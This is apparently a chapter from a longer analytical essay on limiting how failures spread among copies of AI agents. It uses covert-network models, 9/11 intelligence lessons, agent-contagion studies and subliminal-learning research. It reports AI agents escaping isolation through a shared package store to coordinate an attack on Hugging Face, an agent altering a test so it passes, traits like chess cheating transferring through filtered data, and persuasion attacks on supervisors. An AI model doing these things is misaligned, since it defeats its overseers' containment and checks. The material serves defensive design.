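In a star-shaped group of five, one central member knows the other four, and they know only her. Four pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart, so the average distance is 1.6 and I, its reciprocal, is 0.625. This example assumes that everyone is equally likely to be detected and that detection always exposes all of a person's contacts. If the authorities find the central member, nobody stays hidden. If they find one of the others, they also find her, and three of the five stay hidden. S, the average fraction that stays hidden, is therefore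 (0 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.48, and the product of I and S is 0.30.

The same calculation for two other shapes, and for two other kinds of risk, gives these scores:

| Shape | I | I × S if authorities trace a quarter of contacts | I × S if they trace every contact | I × S if they also find well-connected members more easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ring | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
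| Everyone linked to everyone | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The group should let everyone talk to everyone when contacts are hard to trace, and use a star when they are easy to trace. Under these formulas, the best choice switches at p = 50 percent for any number of members, and all three shapes in the table score 0.40 at that point.

In the last column, a member's chance of detection is proportional to their number of contacts plus one. The woman in the middle of the star then has a 38 percent chance of being the one the authorities find, compared with 20 percent for each member of the ring. According to the documentation for *secrecy_graph*, a program that computes these scores, equal risk may be a fair assumption early in an operation, but central members become easier to discover later. For larger groups facing this kind of risk, Lindelauf and colleagues found that the best shapes were reinforced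 rings, which have some extra links, and wheels, which are rings with an added member at the centre.

An extension of the model allows some contacts to be riskier than others. The pair who share the riskiest contact should then have the fewest links to everyone else. This would also make sense in a clan, for example for two copies who must exchange files from an untrusted source.

However, these scores count only the first round of exposure. In the model, if the authorities catch a member at the edge of the star, they find the woman in the middle but never question her about the other three. A wrong rule would spread further, because she would pass it on to everyone. The star is therefore a poor structure for limiting contagion between copies, even though it protects secrets well when contacts are easy to trace.

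Chuang and D'Orsogna also report an estimate for groups in which everybody knows everybody, so that one capture exposes them all. If the authorities detect each link with probability p, they will probably find any group with at least 1/(2p²) members. This threshold is 5,000 members at p = 1 percent and 50 at p = 10 percent, so a group facing ten times the detection probability must be a hundred times smaller to stay below it. Size falls much faster here than in the earlier formula for copies, where ten times as many starting failures made the best partition about a tenth as large.

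The evidence that real groups follow these models is mixed. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* uses data from the group behind the 2002 Bali bombing and a New York heroin network. It finds that networks which balance secrecy and communication stand up well to the capture of their best-connected members. But Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study in which the cells behind attacks in Madrid and South East Asia became more densely connected as the attacks approached and did little to reorganise for secrecy. One explanation is that groups rearrange themselves only when they feel threatened, because changing established contacts takes time and effort. Crossley disputes the idea that secrecy dictates one structure, pointing to wide variation among covert networks. A firm that has never lost a copy could likewise become careless about keeping its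 copies separate, especially before a deadline.

Separate groups can also drift away from their parent. After 2001, al-Qaeda encouraged its affiliates to operate independently, and one of them became the Islamic State, one of al-Qaeda's strongest rivals. Ems in long-isolated partitions might diverge too, though they would start with far more in common.

### Why some organisations use cells and others a hub

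Lindelauf and colleagues treat contact as useful because messages travel along it. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, study how contact can build trust. Criminals can't enforce agreements in court, so a member may give somebody the power to hurt her, for example by revealing where she lives, which gives her a reason to cooperate. One journalist who reported on organised crime had to give his sources his own address and that of his close family. But if the police catch the person who holds the secret, they can find the person who revealed it.

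In an example from the working paper by Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), an organisation has four members, A, B, C and D. Each member who confides in another adds 1 to the organisation's value, and each detection subtracts 2. A and B have already exchanged secrets, and the police have a 25 percent chance of catching each of them. The chance is β for each of C and D, who can either confide in each other or join A and B.

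If β is 30 percent, confiding in D hurts C only when the police catch D and would otherwise have missed C. This has a 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent, chance of happening, so C's expected loss is 0.42. If she joins A and B instead, she is hurt when the police catch at least one of them and would otherwise have missed her. The chance that they catch at least one is about 44 percent, so her expected loss is 0.61, and C and D should form their own pair. If β is 60 percent, the expected loss per member is 0.48 in the pair and only 0.35 from joining A and B, so all four should be connected. The separate pair is better when β is below 7/16, and connecting all four is better when β is above it.

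Baccara and Bar-Isaac prove a general version of this result. If all members are about equally likely to be caught, the best structure is either isolated pairs or no exchange of secrets. If the risks differ enough, the members who are hardest to catch should form a hub, and those who are easiest to catch should confide in it. The police would probably have caught the easiest targets anyway, so a link to the hub adds little to their risk. Members with intermediate risks may still do best in separate pairs.

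The cells have only two members because, in the model, any confidant beyond the first adds risk without adding trust. Copies may learn something from each additional colleague, so this result does not justify putting them in partitions of two. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also find that members who value future cooperation highly enough will cooperate without giving anyone power over them, and should then exchange no secrets. This probably matters more for a clan, which could give up such exchanges without losing much cooperation if its copies trust one another as much as Hanson and Shulman expect.

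In a second version of the model, the police catch people through the illegal work they do. The best structure can then be a hub who holds everyone's secrets but stays hidden because she does none of this work. This resembles one theory about the leadership of the Sicilian Mafia. A firm could likewise protect its coordinators by never giving them letters from strangers to read.

The direction of a link also matters, and it affects secrets and mistakes differently. If C tells A a secret, A's capture endangers C, while C's capture need not endanger A. If C tells A something wrong, A is harmed. Suppose one accountant reads reports from every office but sends nothing back. She can't spread a wrong rule to the offices, but a thief who steals her learns about all of them. Another accountant writes instructions for every office and reads none of their reports. Stealing her reveals little about the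 offices' clients, but one mistake in her instructions can reach every office. A firm therefore needs to know which danger a one-way channel is meant to reduce.

### American intelligence before and after September 2001

The drawbacks of separation became a public issue after the attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the CIA received a report that Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the future hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which was responsible for investigations inside the country, didn't start looking for him until late August 2001.

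The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, found individual errors but also security rules that encouraged "excessive compartmentation" between agencies. An official who shared too much risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties, but the Commission found no punishment for sharing too little. Each agency could protect itself by withholding information while others bore the consequences. An office manager in a divided firm would have the same incentive if her employer blamed her for every error that spread from her office but never for a warning she failed to send.

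The rules were probably only part of the problem. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed memoranda from 1995 for the "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission's staff called this an erroneous oversimplification in a monograph that the Federation of American Scientists reported on after it was declassified.

The Commission wanted to replace the "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" culture, and recommended a network for sharing information across agencies. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. It also required the government to build what became the Information Sharing Environment, a set of arrangements for exchanging information about terrorism.

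Wider sharing also caused problems. The Commission had already noticed that, after the attacks, officials were circulating almost every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the President. A reader who receives every warning has less time to check each one, like the person in the earlier example who had to read 400 memos in a day.

Broad access also let one insider disclose far more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. Most of the cables had nothing to do with her work, but she could reach them through a network that the armed forces and the State Department shared. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its secret files. His case is less relevant to sharing between agencies, because his unusually broad access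 came from working as a system administrator within one of them.

These events show that a barrier can fail by blocking information people need or by letting too much through, and that an organisation is likely to notice only the most recent kind of failure. They don't show how much information should be shared, because nobody can count the attacks that better sharing prevented, and people still disagree about whether the disclosures did more harm than good.

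The Commission proposed that officers writing reports separate the information from the sources and methods behind it, so that more people can read the information without learning how it was obtained. A firm of copied accountants could similarly circulate a new way of filling in a form without the client's name. This works well for secrets because the sensitive details are often different from the useful ones. It doesn't stop a wrong rule from spreading, because the rule is in the part of the message that readers are supposed to use.

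### What a captured copy gives away

Compartments depend on members knowing different things. A human spy who has never heard of an operation can't betray it, and her captors learn little about her colleagues by studying her character. But a copy has the same dispositions and early knowledge as the rest of her clan, so her captors can learn from her how the others would react to flattery, threats or a forged order. Barriers that their employer builds later can't remove what she already shares with them.

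Baccara and Bar-Isaac call all the members whose capture would expose a given person, including that person herself, her "vulnerability set". In their model, the set depends on who has confided in whom, and an organisation can shrink it by removing links between members. A copy has one such set for what she has learned since copying, made up of the copies who share her files, perhaps the people in her office, and another for her dispositions, which contains the whole clan.

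Suppose the firm has 10,000 accountants in ten offices of 1,000, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being stolen. The chance that thieves take at least one copy from a particular office is about 9.5 percent. The chance that they take at least one from the firm, and so learn how every accountant thinks, is about 63 percent. Dividing the firm into 100 offices of 100 lowers the chance of a theft from a particular office to about 1 percent, but the chance of a theft from the firm stays at about 63 percent. An opponent may not need to steal a copy, because anyone can download an AI model with public weights, and customers can question a commercial model for as long as the provider lets them.

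Capture is also worse for the individual copy than for a human spy. Interrogators can save her state, try one approach, and restore her before trying another. If an approach has a 1 percent chance of drawing out a password, and attempts from the same saved state are independent, at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. It is therefore safest to assume that a stolen copy reveals everything she knows. Her colleagues may also get no warning. An arrested spy stops coming to meetings, but a thief can copy an accountant and leave the original working as usual.

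Compartments are also meant to contain disloyalty, and this protection is weaker in a clan too. A service that discovers a traitor normally has little reason to suspect everyone else. But if one copy sells secrets because of a resentment that began before copying, the same offer might tempt thousands of others. Separate offices would stop the copies from recruiting one another, but an outsider could still approach each office with the offer that worked the first time.

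### Secrets that begin after copying

A compartment can still protect passwords, plans and client information that reach one partition after copying, but these secrets must be ones that a stolen copy couldn't work out for herself. If the firm asks each accountant to invent a password, two copies may well choose the same one, just as nearly all the AI agents in the experiment by He and colleagues chose the same first square on a map. The firm can avoid this by using a random number generator to create the passwords.

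Plans are harder to protect than passwords. A thief can give a stolen accountant the facts another office faces and ask what she would do. Her answer will often be a good guess at that office's plan, even though she has never heard the plan. The guess is worse if the plan depends on facts the thief doesn't have, or if the office made part of the decision at random. But random choices also make coordination harder, because friendly offices can't predict them either.

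The firm also has to be careful about which copy it duplicates. Suppose it needs a new payroll office and staffs it with duplicates of an experienced accountant from the mergers office. Every member of the new office starts out knowing the merger clients' secrets, although nobody has sent a message between the offices. To keep the compartments separate, the firm would have to start from an archived copy made before the accountant joined the mergers office, and teach it payroll. A human organisation faces this problem only in a milder form, when it transfers a single employee who remembers her old job.

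An operator can keep compartments apart more easily with AI models, by giving each new session only the files and passwords for its task. But if the operator later trains the model on those sessions, the next version may remember secrets from every compartment and carry them into the others.

How much the firm can repair after a theft depends on what the thief has learned. If the firm knows about the theft, it can replace a password within minutes and change a plan within days. To change a disposition, it would have to retrain every copy or replace the clan with a different one. Before putting copies where thieves can reach them, the firm could test an archived copy to find out which tricks would work on every copy.

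## Which channels between copies to restrict

Separate offices still need to exchange some things, such as warnings, corrected tax tables and the files of clients who move. The firm can narrow a channel without closing it by letting information flow in only one direction, delaying messages, requiring a fixed format, or sending everything through a copy from another clan. How well each of these works depends on the channel. The firm also has to judge its channels together, because a failure that would die out on each channel alone may spread when all of them are open.

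### Technical failures and persuasion

Nagaraj and Lee distinguish two layers of contact between AI agents. On the technical layer, a failed agent damages another directly, for example through a shared tool or a stolen password. On the semantic layer, it persuades the other agent to do the harm with that agent's own permissions. The first is like an accountant putting a faulty formula into a colleague's spreadsheet, and the second is like her convincing the colleague that clients may deduct the whole cost of a car.

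Suppose each copy has c technical contacts, and a failure crosses to each of them with probability q. Each copy can also address c′ others, and persuades each of them with probability p. Theorem 2.21 of Nagaraj and Lee's monograph gives the combined reproduction number in a large population:

b = cq + c′p

The proof applies Newman's percolation method to both layers. A failure can spread through the links that remain on either layer, so the average numbers of remaining links on the two layers add together.

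In their example, cq is 0.8 and c′p is 0.4. Each layer alone is below the threshold of 1, but the sum is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31 percent of the population. An operator who tested only the technical layer would expect outbreaks to average five copies. When Nagaraj and Lee simulated 4,000 agents and raised c′p to 0.8, large outbreaks reached 64 percent.

The theorem also implies that if c′p is above 1 and the operator divides only the technical layer, a large outbreak still reaches at least the share of the firm that persuasion alone would reach. At c′p = 1.5, that is 58 percent, whether the firm has ten offices or a hundred. Dividing only the technical layer can also fail when c′p is below 1. Suppose the firm with values of 0.8 and 0.4 seals its offices technically but lets everyone keep writing to everyone, and the accountants replace their lost technical contacts with colleagues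 in their own office. Each failed copy still leads to 1.2 others on average, and persuasion carries some of these failures into other offices. If the offices are large, the final-size equation again gives an outbreak of about 31 percent of the whole firm.

This assumes that a persuaded copy spreads failures on both layers, as a technically damaged one does. Nagaraj and Lee also consider the case where persuaded copies can only persuade others. The threshold is then max(cq, c′p) = 1, so large outbreaks are possible only if one layer exceeds 1 alone. With 0.8 and 0.4, a technical failure would lead to about eight failed copies on average, counting the original, and then die out. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the sum as the more cautious test, and think it is usually more realistic where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read.

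Persuasion can also make a common-cause failure worse. Suppose 1 percent of the accountants accept new tax forms without checking them, and they can pass this habit on with b = 0.8. By the time a misleading form arrives, about 4.5 percent of the firm will have the habit. The form triggers the failures, but contact between copies has made more of them vulnerable to it.

### Direct messages

Copies use direct messages for questions, requests and urgent warnings. A warning that arrives within minutes can stop an office from using a bad form, and a complete ban on messages would remove that protection.

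In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea could spread among AI agents through ordinary conversation. They gave one of six agents working together on a coding project a belief and an urge to spread it, and let that agent only send direct messages. They counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the belief. In one run, agents assigned to write code started a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded the project in their memories.

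Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents with no task of their own also picked up beliefs more easily.

Two measures reduced the spread. When the infected agent could write to only one other agent, which could then write to the rest, adoption was low because the second agent had to pass the idea on. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. These results are encouraging, but Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected messages that spread well when the first agent could write to everyone, so messages selected for the longer route might do better. Six agents are also too few to show what would happen in a clan of thousands.

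Repeated exposure is also a problem, because copies may treat agreement as evidence. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents tended to follow the majority of the positions they saw, across three models and five ways of wording the instructions. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents shifted more as the number of biased agents they met increased, but not in proportion. In the simple epidemic model, each exposure is a separate chance of adoption. If an accountant has a 5 percent chance of believing the car rule each time she hears it, hearing it from four colleagues gives a chance of about 19 percent. If she follows majorities, the chance could be much higher, even when all four colleagues got the rule from the same note.

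The firm can reduce this effect by labelling each claim with its original source, so that four repetitions are recognised as one report. Nagaraj and Lee suggest two similar controls to limit persuasion. Agents should be able to distinguish their employer's instructions from text passed on by a colleague, and a colleague's request should never carry the employer's authority. An accountant could still read a colleague's message that a client wants a transfer, but she would need the client's own order before making it.

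A fixed format restricts messages further. If offices may send each other only a client number, a form number and an amount, nobody can argue for the car rule in a message. But a form's appearance can still mislead. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents traded on signals marked red or green. When the researchers swapped the colours but left the stated probabilities alone, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors. The firm should therefore standardise how its forms look as well as what they contain. A fixed format also blocks warnings that no form covers, so the firm might let copies send unusual messages through a person who reads them first.

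### Shared files and memory

Shared files let later copies use what earlier ones learned, but they also let copies pick up a mistake after the one that made it has recovered or gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of AgentWorm, a self-spreading attack on AI agents. When AgentWorm was tested, the harmful text was still in the agents' startup files after five restarts in all 90 trials.

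The time a note stays in the file therefore matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose five accountants a day read a note with a wrong rule, and 2 percent of them adopt it. If the note stays for 30 days, it misleads three copies, so this file alone would bring the reproduction number to 3. If notes expire after seven days unless somebody confirms them, the figure falls to 0.7. Confirmation takes time, and it should come from someone who has checked the rule, not from a copy who just finds the note convincing.

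Delaying when other offices can read a note also helps, provided that mistakes are discovered during the delay. If an office discovers its own wrong rules at a constant rate, after three days on average, a one-week delay would keep about 90 percent of them from reaching other offices. It would not stop a mistake that looks correct until the tax authority writes a year later.

The firm can also separate reading from writing. All the offices might read a common library, while each writes only to its own files and a small staff decides what to add to the library. This stops any accountant from sending the car rule directly to the whole firm. The staff need particular protection because an error they make reaches everybody.

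### Shared tools and services

A shared calculator or tax database saves every office from maintaining its own, and may be more useful to the firm than all the messages its copies send each other. It doesn't spread mistakes from one copy to another as long as copies can only use it, but it can if they are able to change it. An accountant who makes a mistake while editing a shared formula passes that mistake to colleagues who never hear her reasoning and have no occasion to question it.

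There is some evidence that failures spread further between agents through web links and shared add-ons than through words alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in the AgentWorm tests, attacks carried by web links or "skills" (add-on packages of instructions for agents) passed through more than four agents on average, out of a maximum of five. Attacks passed on in words alone averaged three, because the text degraded as agents repeated it. A filter that stopped agents from running the harmful command did not always stop them from storing it and passing it on. Such an agent appears unaffected but could do harm later if given wider permissions.

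The best way to narrow this channel is usually to make it one-way. Copies can use the tool and report faults, but only a separate team can alter it. Each office can also have its own installation, which costs more but confines an unauthorised change to that office. The team should then update the offices in turn. If it updates one office a day and faults are noticed within two days, about three of the ten offices get a bad update and the rest can refuse it.

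Tools may also connect copies without anyone planning it, as Wu and colleagues' audit found with shared networks and workspaces. Before the firm restricts its official tools, it should check what else its offices share.

### Common supervisors

A supervisor who reads reports from ten offices can see that three of them have the same odd result, which no single office would notice. But if one office convinces her of the car rule, she may pass it to the other nine in her next instruction. An accountant who works in two offices connects them in the same way, even if she supervises neither.

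Supervisors can be persuaded by the volume of arguments as well as by their quality. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) warns of a "filibuster attack", in which one faulty agent keeps sending long, poor arguments until it sways a vote, a debate or a summary of other agents' summaries. The attack exploits the tendency to treat length as a sign of quality. A firm can counter it by giving each office the same space in the report and asking for figures before explanations.

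A copy from another clan could review instructions. Suppose two reviewers must approve every instruction, and each would miss 20 percent of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 percent. If the reviewers are copies of each other and miss the same ones, 20 percent still get through. Real clans would fall in between, since two accountants from different clans may have learned from the same textbook. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that a technical attack often works on only one kind of system, whereas a persuasive request is written for a task and may work on any mind that does that task.

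### Merged learning

The firm can also merge its copies' learning directly into their minds. With AI models, it can average the weights of versions trained in different offices, or train the next version on work the offices have produced, which engineers call distillation. Ems might one day merge their memories, though nobody knows how. Merged learning is potentially the most valuable channel because it reaches every later copy.

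It spreads mistakes just as widely. Suppose a failed copy has only a one in 10,000 chance of passing its fault into the next version. If the firm runs 10,000 copies of that version, this channel alone adds 1 to the reproduction number, and in a clan of a million it adds 100. Replacing a failed session no longer helps, because the replacement has the same weights.

An experiment published by Cloud and colleagues in July 2025 suggests that removing everything suspicious from the training data may not make this safe. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then trained a "student", which started as the same model without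 the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said owls. This is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through training data that seems unrelated to it.

The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. The change that makes the teacher like owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. When the student learns to produce those numbers, training pushes its weights partly in the same direction as the teacher's, so it also picks up some of the liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.

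Later work extended the effect to traits that matter more than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, kept teacher and student on the same base model and reported these results:

| What the teacher had learned | Training data for the student | Student before or without the trait | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (95% correct) | Answers to unrelated questions | 27% correct | 60% correct |
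| Answering in French after a woman's name | Number lists | 0% French after men's names | 24% French after women's names |
| Cheating at computer chess | Number lists | Cheated in 11% of games | Cheated in 58% of games |

The French result is the most worrying for a firm that tests each new version before using it, because tests will miss a fault that appears only after a particular trigger unless they include that trigger. However, the students were always weaker than their teachers, and some results depended on the training method. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, but don't claim to know how often it would.

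### How robust subliminal learning is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect was a quirk of one training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how many directions the change can take. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

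Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison using the best learning rate for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. So the effect does not depend on LoRA, and training all the weights does not protect a large clan, which produces plenty of data. Penalties meant to keep a student close to its starting point also made transfer stronger.

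Nief and colleagues also found that a Qwen model trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers about favourite animals when given those instructions again, but in only 1 percent under its usual Qwen instructions. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default instructions they had used in training, so their results don't contradict this. This dependence on instructions makes the channel less reliable for an attacker, but it also means that a new version could show no problem in the testing department and behave differently in an office with other standing instructions.

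The rule that teacher and student must share a starting model has turned out to have exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small models a favourite animal and trained other models on their numbers. They counted the students that chose the animal more readily than every comparison student, and measured how far the probability of that choice had risen:

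| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

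Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly. The second row roughly corresponds to two branches of a clan that separated early, which fall between copies and unrelated models.

The advantage of using unrelated models largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain far more information than its finished answers. A liking for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students built on the same model as the teacher were not consistently more susceptible. This is probably partly because the probabilities include the chance of saying "bear". In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained after Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation. Most of this work used very small models and simple preferences, and some of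 the longer training damaged the students' general ability.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found another exception, using ordinary written answers. Their planted trait passed between different models and survived 11 defences, including having another model reword every sample. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges were later often able to find faint traces of the trait in the text, so the text may carry a very subtle open message rather than a hidden one.

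### Why merged learning is a special risk within a clan

Hidden traits pass most strongly between copies of the same AI model. If one office's copies have become careless or disloyal, training the next version on their finished tax returns may pass on the change, even when every return is correct and a person checking them would find nothing to remove. Partitions between offices offer no protection if the firm then trains one new version on every office's work and sends it to all of them.

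A fixed format doesn't solve the problem, because transfer occurred in the original experiment even though it allowed only numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the teacher's, and 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in some Pythia models. In OLMo models, 5 to 36 percent remained. Draganov and colleagues showed that rewording by another clan is not reliable either.

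In these experiments, the biased teacher usually wrote all the training data, whereas a single failed accountant would contribute one part in 10,000 of the firm's, so its influence would be heavily diluted. A trait that had already spread to half the copies would be much less diluted. The firm should therefore be most reluctant to merge its copies' learning after an outbreak, although that may be when it most wants to teach them all the lesson.

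Messages may also carry hidden traits between copies, even without training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) mentions work in which biases spread between agents through the text in their prompts. A bias picked up this way would at least end with the session, unless the agent saved the text.

The evidence for ems is only suggestive. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version of the same model. The trained model became misaligned, while training on the ordinary version's self-descriptions had no similar effect. If merged memories worked like this, an em accountant who received a colleague's memories of a tax case might also acquire some of the colleague's resentment towards the firm.

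The safest way to share a lesson is to write it as a rule that someone can check, then add that rule to the copies' instructions without changing their weights. When the firm needs retraining, each office could train only on its own work. If the firm wants one version for everybody, it could test that version in one office for some months first and keep the older version unchanged as a fallback. It could also start the new version from a different base model and train it on finished answers rather than probabilities, which would weaken hidden transfer but not rule it out.

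### Choosing what to close first

A firm with many channels should start with those that add most to the reproduction number for each unit of value they provide. If channel i adds bᵢ and is worth vᵢ, the firm ranks its channels by bᵢ/vᵢ and closes the highest first, until b is low enough. Here is an invented example, using the sum from Theorem 2.21:

| Channel through the whole firm | Adds to b | Value, as a share of output | b per 1% of output | Order of closing |
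|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that copies can edit | 0.4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | First |
| Direct messages | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5 | Second |
| Shared notes | 0.6 | 3.0% | 0.2 | Third |

With all three channels open, b is 1.5 and a large outbreak reaches 58 percent of the firm. Closing the editable tools lowers b to 1.1 and the outbreak to about 18 percent. Closing direct messages as well lowers b to 0.6, so the average outbreak is 2.5 copies. Together, the two closures reduce the firm's output by 1.4 percent. Closing only the shared notes, the most dangerous channel, would have reduced output by 3 percent and left b at 0.9, with an average outbreak of ten copies.

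The firm should rank narrowing a channel alongside closing one. Suppose an expiry date on shared notes cuts their contribution to b from 0.6 to 0.2 and reduces output by 0.2 percent. That removes 2 units of b per 1 percent of output lost, more than closing any channel would. The firm should therefore narrow shared notes first, even though they ranked last for closing, and then close the editable tools. Together these steps bring b to 0.7 and reduce output by 0.6 percent, and the firm can leave direct messages open.

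This plan also works under Nagaraj and Lee's alternative assumption. If persuaded copies can pass on only persuasion, closing only the tools leaves messages and notes at a combined 1.1, and large outbreaks remain possible. Adding the expiry date lowers persuasion to 0.7. Supervisors need more caution than their average contribution suggests, like the coordinators with 500 contacts in the earlier example. Merged learning needs a separate limit because a single bad version can reach every copy at once.

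The firm will have to repeat the measurements after each change, because copies who lose one channel may find a substitute, as supposedly isolated AI agents did in 2026. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) warns that a crossing probability measured in one setting may not hold once agents adapt. It describes an agent that repaired a failing test by changing the test to match the code. If the accountants start putting their arguments for the car rule in the comments field of a form, the firm should rank the form as a message channel.

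## The 2026 case of isolated AI agents that found a way to communicate

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI gave each agent its own task and intended it to work alone, in a partition of one. But about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

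Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from advanced AI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### One store that every agent used

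The agents ran in separate containers, but they fetched software packages from the same internal store. They could see signs of one another's activity there, and some began to leave messages. Giving the agents separate containers but a shared store was a mistake, because the store let them communicate.

OpenAI found that agents in training had been leaving each other messages in the store since May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert noticed that agents in a test were using the store as a message board, but they let the test continue. Heavy use by agents brought the store down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were leaving messages in the new store.

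The erased messages couldn't have prompted the agents to do this. But OpenAI had trained the main model while its agents had access to the earlier board, and found that the training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. Every copy probably started with that habit, so erasing the messages couldn't remove it.

The agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and some also exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication that went through the store, but closing that board alone might have moved the traffic elsewhere.

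### Few agents reached the board, but most of its regular users joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues give these figures:

| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI started | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that posted in the board's first three hours | 53 |
| Agents that posted in its first six hours | 76 |
| Agents that took part in the board by 13 July | About 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |

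OpenAI has kept the exact number of agents confidential. Even if it started only 20,000, the board reached just 6 percent of them. Most of the others probably had less reason to look for help. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

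Copies of one mind can differ a good deal in how easily they fail because they do different work. An accountant with an ordinary return has no reason to search the stationery cupboard, but one with a form nobody could complete may search everywhere. A firm could probably prevent some initial failures by letting its copies report that a task is impossible and stop.

Once agents were using the board, the attack spread quickly among them. On 11 July, one agent found a method that worked against Hugging Face, and a second repeated it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board who were taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The higher figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so it is less informative about newcomers. It may also include agents that joined the attack only briefly.

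The case combines common-cause failure and contagion. Many of the agents would probably have looked for a way to cheat even if they had been running alone, because they had similar dispositions and faced the same kind of impossible task. But hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face only after another agent's success appeared on the board. The figures can't be used to calculate a reproduction number, because agents could find the board on their own and a single post could reach every agent on it. The incident shows adoption on a large scale, though without a comparison group, whereas the Tencent experiment tested single handovers.

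### Teams, volunteers and coordinators

Some agents with identical tasks formed teams with their "exact duplicates". The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and could run for much longer. The newer agent then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that came from this agent. A rule limiting the average number of contacts per copy would do little about a coordinator like this.

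The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could fill in the gaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, limiting message length would restrict a clan less than a mixed group. Despite their similarity, the agents duplicated work and ignored one another's requests to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 of them began signing their messages so that others could check who had written them.

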